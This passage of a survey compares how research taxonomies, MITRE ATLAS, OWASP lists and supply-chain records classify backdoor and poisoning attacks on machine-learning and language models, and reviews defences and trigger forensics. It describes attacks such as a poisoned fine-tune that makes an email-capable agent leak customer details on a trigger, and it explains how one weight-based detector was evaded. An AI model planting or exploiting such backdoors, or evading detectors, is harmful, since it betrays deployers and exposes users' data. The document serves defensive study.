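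Bit flips in a deployed model are harder to classify because they fit Vassilev and colleagues' description of model poisoning as directly modifying a trained model, but not their definition of poisoning as an attack during training. Their glossary mentions Rowhammer only as a way to learn secrets stored in memory.

### Translating between the schemes

The table gives the nearest equivalent terms in five of the schemes.

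| Scheme | Lowers accuracy overall | Causes errors on chosen clean inputs | Plants a backdoor through data | Plants a backdoor by editing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Data poisoning | No matching type of poisoning | Backdoor attack | Backdoor attack |
| Li and colleagues | Classical data poisoning | Advanced data poisoning | Poisoning-based backdoor attack | Weights-oriented backdoor attack |
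| Goldblum and colleagues | Untargeted training-only attack | Targeted training-only attack | Attack on both training and testing | No exact term if the edit comes after training |
| Cinà and colleagues | Indiscriminate poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor poisoning | No exact term, with outsourced training closest |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Availability poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor poisoning or clean-label backdoor | Model poisoning |

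The last column is the hardest to translate because the surveys by Goldblum et al. and Cinà et al. mainly cover attacks on training data. Readers who rely on such surveys could easily miss handcrafted weights and bit flips. ImpNet doesn't fit any of the five schemes well. Its nearest equivalent in the NIST index is supply-chain model poisoning, although the attacker alters a compiler rather than the model.

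## Where do backdoors fit in MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and supply-chain frameworks?

Research taxonomies such as NIST's start from the attack on a model, while the frameworks security teams use every day start from the organisation under attack. Some list the steps an intruder takes, others rank the risks an organisation faces, and supply-chain frameworks set out the records a supplier should provide with a file. Nobody designed these frameworks to classify backdoors, so one backdoor attack usually matches several entries.

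### The steps of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). It follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both catalogues group attacks by tactic and technique, where a tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

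Release 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS lists 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact (MITRE, 2026). According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, two are specific to AI. AI Model Access describes how much access the attacker has to a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparation, including building the backdoor that a poisoning attack will plant. The May 2026 release had about 101 techniques, or 170 counting sub-techniques. These numbers change with each release, so CyberDefenders recommends citing the release.

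Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. The table lists the entries most relevant to backdoors and omits the "AML." prefix from every identifier. Sub-techniques have the same tactics as their parent technique.

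| Identifier | Name | What the attacker does | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0010 | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Gets into a system through part of its AI supply chain | Initial Access | Realized |
| T0010.000 | Hardware | Disrupts or manipulates the hardware supply | | Feasible |
| T0010.001 | AI Software | Compromises frameworks, inference engines or other tools | | Realized |
| T0010.002 | Data | Compromises datasets, or labels from a hired service | | Realized |
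| T0010.003 | Model | Compromises a model that the victim downloads | | Realized |
| T0010.004 | Container Registry | Replaces packaged software, which may include a model | | Demonstrated |
| T0010.005 | AI Agent Tool | Compromises a tool that an agent uses | | Realized |
| T0018 | Manipulate AI Model | Alters a model or the files supplied with it | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Realized |
| T0018.000 | Poison AI Model | Changes the weights, directly or through training | | Demonstrated |
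| T0018.001 | Modify AI Model Architecture | Adds or removes layers or other operations | | Demonstrated |
| T0018.002 | Embed Malware | Hides malicious code in the model file | | Realized |
| T0018.003 | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Alters a chat template or similar component | | Demonstrated |
| T0020 | Training Data Poisoning | Alters training data, labels or feedback | Persistence | Realized |
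| T0043.004 | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adds a trigger to an input | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| T0115 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Releases a poisoned dataset, model or tool | Resource Development | Realized |
| T0115.000 | Datasets | Releases a poisoned dataset | | Demonstrated |
| T0115.001 | Models | Releases a poisoned model | | Realized |
| T0115.002 | AI Agent Tools | Releases a poisoned tool | | Realized |

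Persistence means keeping a foothold in a system after a restart or password change. A backdoor fits this tactic well because it can remain in the model after the attacker loses access to the data.

Older guides list T0020 as "Poison Training Data" and have an entry called "Publish Poisoned Datasets", which is now T0115.000. An archived list at AICSR has both old names, and MITRE still uses "Poison Training Data" in its description of T0010.002.

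The definition of T0020 has also changed. In an older version, copied at Hack Liberty, poisoning plants a weakness that the Insert Backdoor Trigger technique later activates, which seems to imply that all data poisoning produces a backdoor. The current definition lists a backdoor as one possible effect, along with targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, and lower performance. This is closer to how most research surveys use the term "poisoning".

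### Known attacks in ATLAS

The ATLAS entry Poison AI Model (T0018.000) is much broader than the categories in research surveys. It includes editing the weights directly, training on poisoned data, further fine-tuning and any other interference with training. BadNets, BadEdit and altered loss code therefore share an identifier, although Li and colleagues separate poisoning attacks from attacks that edit weights. Malicious data ordering also fits here more easily than in most schemes. The entry does not require a trigger, so it also covers attacks that only make a model less accurate.

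The table matches some attacks from earlier sections to their nearest entries.

| Attack | Nearest entry | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Corner mark from a data contributor | T0020, with T0018.000 for the resulting model | Well, but it needs two identifiers |
| Handcrafted weights | T0018.000 | Well, but poisoned training has the same identifier |
| Tang and colleagues' added module | T0018.001 | Well, since the entry mentions adding a separate network |
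| Altered chat template | T0018.003 | Well, in an entry created in July 2026 |
| ImpNet's altered compiler | T0010.001 | Covers how the compiler reaches the victim, but not the backdoor |
| Bit flips in memory | T0018.000 | Partly, since the weights change but the model file does not |

The hardware entry, T0010.000, concerns the supply of hardware, so it doesn't fit Rowhammer, in which the attacker exploits a running machine that nobody has tampered with.

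MITRE applies its Insert Backdoor Trigger entry only to predictive AI, so the entry does not cover a phrase that activates a backdoor in a language model. It also describes an adversary who adds the trigger, which leaves out innocent users who supply the trigger themselves, such as somebody who mentions Ed Wood in a film review. Another entry, LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, has a similar name but covers a malicious instruction that takes effect after some event, which can happen in a model that has no backdoor.

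The maturity label "Realized" in ATLAS does not necessarily mean that criminals already use backdoored models. Manipulate AI Model has this label, but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, does too. Poison AI Model and Modify AI Model Architecture, which cover most of the model backdoors in the research literature, are both labeled "Demonstrated". Training Data Poisoning is "Realized", but the attacks on Tay and VirusTotal, two poisoning incidents among MITRE's case studies, involved no trigger.

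### OWASP's ranked risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its lists of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Its lists for AI are meant to help developers and security staff decide what to work on first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP published the third version of its list for language-model applications on 4 August 2026. SC Media gives the order:

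1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Backdoors have no entry of their own and fall mainly under the fourth and fifth entries. Bugcrowd describes the supply-chain risk as compromised models, datasets, plugins or dependencies entering a system. It describes poisoning as manipulating training data so that a model's behaviour changes "on a trigger", which is nearly a definition of a backdoor. That description would exclude attacks that merely make a model less accurate, the only kind Gao and colleagues call "data poisoning".

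The two entries overlap whenever a backdoored model comes from outside, because the supply-chain entry covers how the model arrived and the poisoning entry covers what is wrong with it. Invicti reports that the 2026 supply-chain entry includes "artifact-trust failure" and that the poisoning entry has absorbed "fine-tuning subversion". A company that trusts a maliciously fine-tuned model it downloaded seems to have both problems.

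OWASP numbers its LLM risks by rank, so a risk's identifier changes when its rank does. Data and model poisoning was LLM04 in the 2025 list and is LLM05 in the 2026 list, where LLM04 is supply chain. Bugcrowd still uses the earlier numbers. A security report that mentions "LLM04" without a year could be referring to either risk.

Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place because excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) rose from sixth to third, so their lower ranks don't show that backdoors have become less dangerous. The ranking also draws on a vote and incident data, and Invicti reports that the two fully matched on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure.

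A second OWASP list covers agents. Its first edition, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Two entries are especially relevant. ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers compromised third-party models and tools, and ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers attacks like AgentPoison. The new language-model list distinguishes a model used as a component from one used as an actor. According to Cyber Security News, teams should use both lists when a model has tools, lasting memory and permission to act. An appendix maps each of the ten language-model risks to ATLAS, which helps teams get from a broad risk to specific techniques.

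OWASP also has a guide that groups threats by when they occur. This grouping is closer to the stages in research surveys, although the guide uses stages mainly to organize security controls. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends protecting the systems on which developers build AI, and counts training data, test data, model parameters and technical documentation as sensitive. For agents, it also recommends protecting the integrity of stored plans and templates.

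### Records that come with a model

Supply-chain frameworks instead specify evidence that a supplier can give about a file, so that users don't have to rely on the file's name or popularity.

A checksum is the simplest evidence that no attacker has modified a file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, called a hash, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. If the publisher announces the file's hash, a user can calculate the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two. MITRE recommends this check for all AI files.

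A checksum is little use if an attacker can replace both the file and the announced value. A digital signature avoids this problem because the publisher signs H(w) with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against H(w′). If the check succeeds and nobody has stolen the secret key, the publisher signed exactly this file.

Build provenance is a record of how a file was made. The best-known framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which comes from ordinary software. A SLSA record identifies a program's source code, the service that built it and the instructions that service followed. The lowest level only requires the producer to supply a record, while higher levels require the build service to sign it and to prevent the program's own developers from forging it.

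The equivalent record for a model would identify the training code, datasets, starting model and computers used. It is harder to check than a record for ordinary software. Someone who doubts where a program came from can sometimes rebuild it and get an identical file, but retraining a model often gives slightly different weights, even with the same data and settings.

MITRE describes an AI bill of materials as a full inventory of the resources used to build an AI system, possibly including the source of each dataset and every change made to it. The main benefit is that if researchers find poison in a public dataset, a company with accurate inventories can quickly identify which of its models used that dataset. MITRE also advises developers to sign the inventory, since an attacker could otherwise edit it.

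| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file matches an announced value | Who announced the value |
| Signature | Who signed the file, and that it has not changed since | Whether the signer is honest or checked the model |
| Build provenance | Which process and inputs produced the file | Whether the inputs were clean |
| Bill of materials | Which components the developer listed | Whether the list is complete or the components are safe |

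### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Checking a signature requires only the file, the signature and the key. The check doesn't run the model, so it can't detect what the model does when a trigger appears. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the signer signed, so a model that was poisoned before signing still passes.

Whether a signature protects against a backdoored model depends mainly on when the attacker acts. If someone replaces the model on a download site after the publisher has signed it, the hash changes and the check fails. If a data contributor has poisoned the training set, the backdoor is already in the weights when the publisher, who may not know about it, signs them, so the check succeeds. The check also succeeds if the publisher is the attacker.

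A signature also fails to protect users who don't know whose key to expect. In a 2023 exercise described by MITRE, a security researcher created accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that impersonated real organisations. Employees of those organisations asked to join, and the researcher gained full access to any models they uploaded, including the ability to replace them. If the fake accounts had signed their models, the signatures would have been valid for accounts that the employees wrongly believed were their employers'.

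Even a publisher with a good record can turn malicious. MITRE's catalogue lists Reputation Inflation, a technique in which the attacker builds up real downloads and a history of legitimate projects, often releasing harmless versions first. In a "rug pull", the attacker waits until many people use the product and then publishes a malicious version. The harmless and malicious versions can both have valid signatures from the same key.

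Signing is still worth doing because it rules out attackers who can alter the file after it leaves the publisher. If the signature covers the whole package, it also protects the chat template and other supporting files. But to show that the weights are clean, a supplier would need evidence of how the model behaves on every possible trigger. MITRE covers model behavior in a separate measure, Validate AI Model, which includes testing for backdoor triggers.

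### One poisoned model in every framework

Suppose an attacker takes a clean public language model and fine-tunes it to send customers' details to the attacker when a certain product name appears in its input. The attacker publishes the modified model from an account with a good reputation. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its own clean data and deploys it as a customer service agent that can send email. A customer then asks about the product.

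The table shows which parts of this attack each framework names. The last column assumes that everyone signs their files and keeps accurate records.

| Step | ATLAS | OWASP, language-model list | Signatures and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker fine-tunes the model on poisoned examples | T0018.000, Poison AI Model | Data and model poisoning | The record would show the poisoned dataset, but not that it is poisoned |
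| Attacker publishes the model | T0115.001, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, and T0111, Reputation Inflation | Supply chain | The signature identifies the account |
| Company downloads and loads it | T0010.003, AI Supply Chain Compromise, and T0011.000, Unsafe AI Artifacts | Supply chain | The signature is valid |
| Company fine-tunes it on clean data | No entry | No entry | The inventory lists the downloaded model |
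| Company deploys it with email access | No entry | Excessive agency, if the access is unnecessary | The company's own signature is valid |
| Customer supplies the trigger | No entry for generative AI | No entry | Nothing |
| Agent sends out customer details | T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sensitive information disclosure | Nothing |

ATLAS describes in the most detail what the attacker does before the company gets the model. It has identifiers for publishing the model and building a reputation, which most research taxonomies leave out. NIST's index would put much of this under one heading, supply-chain model poisoning.

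ATLAS has gaps where someone other than the attacker acts. The company's fine-tuning and the customer's question have no identifiers because they are not attacks, though the fine-tuning may determine whether the backdoor still works. MITRE mentions in the entry for T0010.003 that victims commonly fine-tune the models they download, but a list of techniques has no place to record whether the attack still works afterward.

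OWASP's list names fewer steps, but it includes the company's decision to give the agent more access than it needed, a weakness that ATLAS's techniques do not describe. Limiting the agent to approved addresses could stop the leak even if nobody found the backdoor.

The signatures are valid throughout, and the company's own signature could make matters worse, because any business that bought the fine-tuned model would see a reputable company's name instead of the attacker's account. Only the provenance record and the inventory still identify the original download. The company could use them to trace the problem once somebody discovered it, but they wouldn't reveal it beforehand.

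OWASP's categories are too broad to determine whether a company should inspect its dataset or the model it downloaded. Suppose the company in the scenario had instead downloaded a clean model and fine-tuned it on a poisoned public dataset. In ATLAS, the attack would become Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data, and Training Data Poisoning. In OWASP's list, it would still be a supply-chain risk and a poisoning risk.

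MITRE recommends that security testers submit a modified model through the organisation's usual route for acquiring models to see whether its checks for origin, signing and approval stop it. This tests the procedure as well as the scanner, which matters because even a good scanner doesn't help if developers can download a model without scanning it.

### Malware in a model file

News reports about "malicious models" often refer to ordinary malicious code in a model file rather than a backdoor in the neural network. This code can run when the file is loaded if the file uses a format such as Python's pickle.

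MITRE describes a case that the security company ReversingLabs reported in February 2025. Models on Hugging Face contained code that gave the attackers remote control of any computer that loaded them. Hugging Face scanned uploaded models with a program called Picklescan, which had to read a whole file to assess it. The attackers appear to have damaged the files deliberately, and the malicious code ran before loading failed. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner.

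Malicious code in a model file runs when somebody loads the file, whereas a model backdoor is triggered by a particular input. A scanner can look for unsafe commands without knowing anything about neural networks, and storing the weights in a format that cannot run code prevents the code from running. Neither defense affects a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are only numbers and would pass the same scan and behave the same way in a safer format.

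MITRE classifies each case study as either an incident, which involves real attackers, or an exercise, which researchers or security testers carry out. The table compares five case studies that people might cite as evidence of backdoored models.

| Case | Type | What happened | Model backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, 2025 | Incident | Code in model files gave attackers control of computers | No |
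| PyTorch dependency, 2022 | Incident | A malicious package exposed information from computers that installed it | No |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Exercise | Researchers altered a language model to give a false fact and uploaded it | Borderline |
| Mobile apps, 2021 | Exercise | Researchers found 54 Android apps vulnerable to having a backdoor injected into their models | Yes |
| Exposed container registries, 2023 | Exercise | Researchers found models that outsiders could have replaced | Only the opportunity |

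PoisonGPT is a borderline case of a backdoor because no separate trigger activates the false fact. One could call the topic a semantic trigger, but "targeted poisoning" describes the attack equally well.

In the last case, Trend Micro's researchers found more than 8,000 exposed registries, about 70% of which let outsiders change the contents. Trend Micro calls its case study a "real-world data poisoning attack", which sounds more serious than what it found. MITRE lists the same case as an exercise and describes what the exposure could have allowed. The findings are evidence of a serious weakness in real systems, but they don't show that an attacker planted a backdoor in one.

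Malware has continued to appear in model repositories. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that in May 2026, researchers found some in the repository then at the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. It adds that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gives a figure for how often data poisoning happens. The lack of confirmed incidents involving model backdoors is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, particularly since a successful one would leave few signs. Network traffic or unfamiliar processes can expose a program that takes over a computer, but a backdoored model's behavior may look like an ordinary mistake.

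The word "backdoor" is also confusing when applied to agents. MITRE cites a report titled "The Postmark Backdoor" about an agent email tool that stole users' messages. MITRE classes this kind of attack as poisoning a tool's implementation, and gives the example of a tool that sends the requested email but secretly copies it to the attacker. The malicious instructions are in the tool's code, so replacing or retraining the model would not stop the attack, and the user would have to remove the tool.

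## What do the classifications reveal and hide?

A useful classification should help a defender who knows an attack's category work out where to look. OWASP's categories were too broad to show whether a company should inspect its dataset or its model. Research taxonomies are more detailed, and some surveys list suitable defences beside each type of attack.

### Matching defences to attacks

Gao and colleagues divide defences into four classes. Blind removal tries to weaken any backdoor without first checking for one, for example by cutting out little-used neurons and fine-tuning the rest. Offline inspection examines the training data or the model before deployment. Online inspection checks inputs or the model's behaviour during use. Post-backdoor removal repairs the model once an inspection has found a backdoor. The table shows which of the first three classes they suggest for each attack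 surface.

| Attack surface | Blind removal | Offline, data | Offline, model | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outsourcing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pretrained | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data collection | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Collaborative learning | No | No | Yes | No |
| Post-deployment | No | No | No | Yes |

Offline data inspection appears only once because data collection is the only case where the defender holds the poisoned examples. A hired trainer or a model publisher has no reason to hand them over, and a federated-learning server doesn't receive the participants' data. Spectral Signatures needs the examples because it trains a model on the suspicious dataset, records how an inner layer represents each example, removes the outliers in each class and trains again.

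Online inspection applies most widely because it doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. One such method, STRIP, mixes each incoming image with several others and compares the model's answers. The answers normally vary, but a strong trigger produces the same answer every time. STRIP works less well if the trigger works only on images from some classes, so its success depends on the kind of trigger, which the attack surface does not determine.

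Some of the gaps in the table are hard to justify. A user who collected the data and trained the model can inspect that model offline, and Gao and colleagues themselves describe offline model inspection as suitable for data collection too. One suggested defence also requires training 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models to learn the difference, which a customer who outsourced training probably cannot afford.

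*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* sorts defences along the same axes as attacks, such as injection stage, trigger type and labelling, to match the two more closely. This helps expose gaps, such as attacks that edit a trained model's weights, which call for integrity checks instead of data cleaning.

However, the same defence often appears in several places. Activation Clustering, which groups training examples by the activity they produce inside the network, appears under at least eight headings in the survey. Under one of them, the survey describes the method as needing no access to the training set, while Gao and colleagues list it among the defences that require the poisoned data.

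Surveys also disagree about when Spectral Signatures acts. The vision survey puts it before training, Abad and colleagues during training, and Wu and colleagues after training. Each choice is defensible, because the method trains a model, uses that model to clean the data and then trains another. But a reader looking for defences to use before training would find it only in the vision survey.

### Do defences work outside their category?

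Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench includes 11,492 evaluations of an attack against a defence, using four image datasets and four architectures. One of its measures is the defence effectiveness rate,

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

where a rise in either counts as zero. A perfect defence against a perfect attack scores 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

Most defences scored well against BadNets but poorly against Blended, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Wu and colleagues classify both as data poisoning, and both use false labels. A defender who knew that an attacker could change only the data would therefore still not have known which defences to trust.

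A higher poisoning rate sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. For several defences that fine-tune on clean images, the attack success rate remaining after the defence rose with the poisoning rate at first, then dropped sharply. In a clean-label attack that Wu and colleagues examined, the model poisoned at a rate of 5% already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed it. At 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning had more errors to correct and apparently disrupted the backdoor as well.

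Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments with five attacks. On CIFAR-100, the defences PDB and NAD reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% or less for simple triggers while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. No defence did as well against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The best compromise, Trap and Replace, left ASR at about 22% and clean accuracy at about 53%. Two other defences lowered ASR further, but their clean accuracy fell below 10%.

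A defence that works against a difficult attack can fail against an easy one. For example, Compatibility Clustering left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Changing the dataset could also reverse a result. Only Meta-Sift worked well on ImageNet, with an ASR of at most 0.7% and clean accuracy of about 71% against three attacks, but its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 9% and 13%, whatever the poisoning rate.

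Abad and colleagues tested the defences only on images and used each one's default settings, which probably made some look worse than they are. Even so, their results are a reason not to apply defences just in case. When the CIFAR-100 training data contained no poison, average accuracy after a defence ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%.

Another approach is to avoid guessing the category. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, present a detector that makes no assumption about the type of trigger and needs no clean images. For each class c, it starts from random inputs and searches for the input x that maximises the margin

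g_c(x) − max g_k(x), taken over all other classes k,

where g_c(x) is the model's raw score for class c. A backdoor tends to give its target class an unusually large maximum margin, which the detector flags as an anomaly. The attack has to be fairly successful to leave this sign. An attacker who controls training and knows about the detector can also try to hide it, although the calculation is slow.

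### What can a finished model reveal?

Suppose a data contributor adds 600 stamped images to a training set, and in a second case a hired trainer adds the same images to the same set. If the training code and the random numbers are also the same, the two networks will have identical weights, and inspecting them could not show which person was responsible. When an attack happened can be just as hard to recover. If an attacker flips a bit in a weight before the model is saved, the resulting file is the same as if the attacker had made that change to the saved file.

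Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the model. Shan and others' *Poison Forensics* covers tracing data poisoning attacks back from the network, and *UTrace* (2024) covers forensics for private collaborative learning. An investigator can trace an attack to particular training examples only if those examples still exist and someone can examine them. If the attacker edited the finished weights, there are no poisoned examples to find.

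A defender may still be able to recover the trigger from the model. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on language models memorising some of their poisoned examples. It prompts the model to reproduce them, looks for recurring pieces of text, and ranks these by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The defender needs to run the model and see its internal workings, but doesn't need the training data.

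The scanner's approach suits triggers that are fixed phrases better than triggers defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This suggests that a semantic trigger may leave little memorised text to recover, though the test covered only this kind of sampling, not the whole scanner.

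*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that requires even less from the defender. It scores every token in the vocabulary using only the weights of a fine-tuned model, without running the model or using any data. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knew which part of the network the method scanned could avoid fine-tuning that part and fill it with other values. The method then recovered the trigger in none of 16 cases, and in the eight models filled with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

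A phrase that activates a backdoor may not be the trigger the attacker chose. *TokenScanner* (2026) searches the vocabulary of add-on weights for image generators, and often finds words close to the trigger that also activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also made backdoored language models give harmful answers. An investigator therefore can't rely on a recovered phrase to identify the attacker.

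The difference also affects repair. Gao and colleagues describe an image classifier on which the real trigger still had an attack success rate of about 50% after retraining on a reconstructed trigger. Retraining on many possible triggers reduced this to 9.1%, but the defender had to know the trigger's size and shape.

Other research looks for the mechanism that connects the trigger to the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models in which a fixed phrase changes the output from English to French or German. It found internal features that distinguished prompts with the phrase from prompts without it almost perfectly. Switching off many of these features hardly affected the behaviour, because separate features carried the signal onwards and controlled the output language. A defender who removes the features that respond most clearly to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor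 working.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied similar backdoors planted during pretraining, in models with up to 24 billion parameters. They compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads were in both groups, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when the number of shared heads is divided by the number of distinct heads across the two groups. The backdoor largely used the same components the model normally uses for language, so there was no separate malicious part that might have shown how it was planted.

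### Six attacks on five axes

The table classifies six attacks from earlier sections. Altered loss code counts as data poisoning, as it does for Li and colleagues, and a compiled program counts as part of the model. "Before", "during" and "after" refer to training. The architectural backdoor is the version in which the user keeps the design but trains new weights.

| Attack | Data or model | Stage | Access | Knowledge needed | Effect |
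|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner mark from a contributor | Data | Before | Supplies data | No victim data or weights | Chosen answer |
| Clean-label images | Data | Before | Supplies data | A substitute model | Chosen answer |
| Loss code in the face counter | Data | During | Supplies software | No victim data or weights | Second task |
| Architectural backdoor | Model | Before | Supplies a design | No victim data or weights | Unpredictable answer |
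| ImpNet | Model | After | Supplies software | No victim data or weights | Chosen answer |
| OneFlip | Model | After | Runs a program on the same machine | The victim's weights | Chosen answer |
| **Pairs merged, out of 15** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Grouping two attacks together does no harm if the same check works for both. Classifying by access groups the loss code with ImpNet, and reviewing the supplied software is a sensible response to either. Classifying by stage is less helpful when it groups the corner mark with the architectural backdoor, because cleaning the dataset can remove the stamped images but not the extra path in the network's design. Classifying by data or model groups the loss code with the two sets of poisoned images, although the loss code leaves nothing to find in the stored data.

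Classifying attacks by the attacker's knowledge groups four that have little else in common. A defender can learn from this that keeping the data and weights secret would not have stopped any of them, but not where to look. Classifying by effect groups the corner mark, the clean-label images, ImpNet and OneFlip. This is reasonable for estimating the damage from a wrong answer but useless for choosing what to inspect.

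The corner-mark and clean-label attacks are the hardest pair to tell apart using the first five axes. They differ only in attacker knowledge, because the clean-label attacker needs a substitute model. It matters more to a defender that only the corner-mark images have false labels. Recording that difference takes a sixth axis, labelling, which the vision survey includes.

No two of the five axes together separate all 15 pairs of attacks, but access, knowledge and any one of the other three do. These counts depend on which attacks are in the table and how finely each axis divides them. Clifford and colleagues' 24 insertion points, for instance, would separate the stamped images from the architectural backdoor. A scheme that gave every attack its own category would separate every pair, but it would be no more informative than a list of names.

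### What the schemes leave out

Gao and colleagues' table of attack surfaces has no columns for the attacker's costs, the number of victims or the likelihood of an attack, although their text discusses victims. Likelihood is harder to add because there are few confirmed incidents to count. Defences also take time to run, but Abad and colleagues found running times in only about 5% of the papers they reviewed. In their own experiments, several defences did not finish within ten hours.

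Most schemes also assume a single attacker. The vision survey describes DBA, in which several participants in federated learning each contribute part of a backdoor pattern, so none of them looks especially suspicious. Listing each participant's access would understate what they can do together. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) treats attackers who act independently as a separate problem.

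Whether a defence works can depend on whether attackers cooperate. Gao and colleagues suggest buying models from several suppliers and accepting an answer only if most of the models give it. Two dishonest suppliers are unlikely to choose the same trigger by chance, but they could easily agree on one. The category "outsourcing" doesn't distinguish suppliers who cooperate from suppliers who act independently.

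A category with few published attacks may be hard to exploit, or researchers may have neglected it. In 2020, Gao and colleagues found relatively little work on code poisoning and post-deployment attacks. Research on defences is also uneven. Of the defences Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% act after training, 33% during it and fewer than 5% before it. Over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and none of the five most often tested attacks was newer than 2021.

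About 58% of the proposed defences in Abad and colleagues' data considered an adaptive attacker, which does not match their statement that tests against such attackers are very rare. The count is safer to rely on than the statement, though the defences that considered an adaptive attacker were not necessarily tested against a strong one.

Despite these omissions, simple schemes that classify attacks by access are useful because a security team can apply them before an attack is discovered, when it has to decide what to check. A company can usually tell from its contracts and download records whether it downloaded a model, bought a dataset or hired a trainer. It won't know the trigger, the intended effect or how much the attacker knew until somebody has found the backdoor.

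Simple categories are also easier to explain to people outside the field. A manager who doesn't know what a clean-label attack is can still understand "we didn't train this model ourselves" and ask the supplier for the training data or pay for an inspection. Those steps could provide the evidence a defence needs, though the category is too broad for the manager to choose a defence from it alone.
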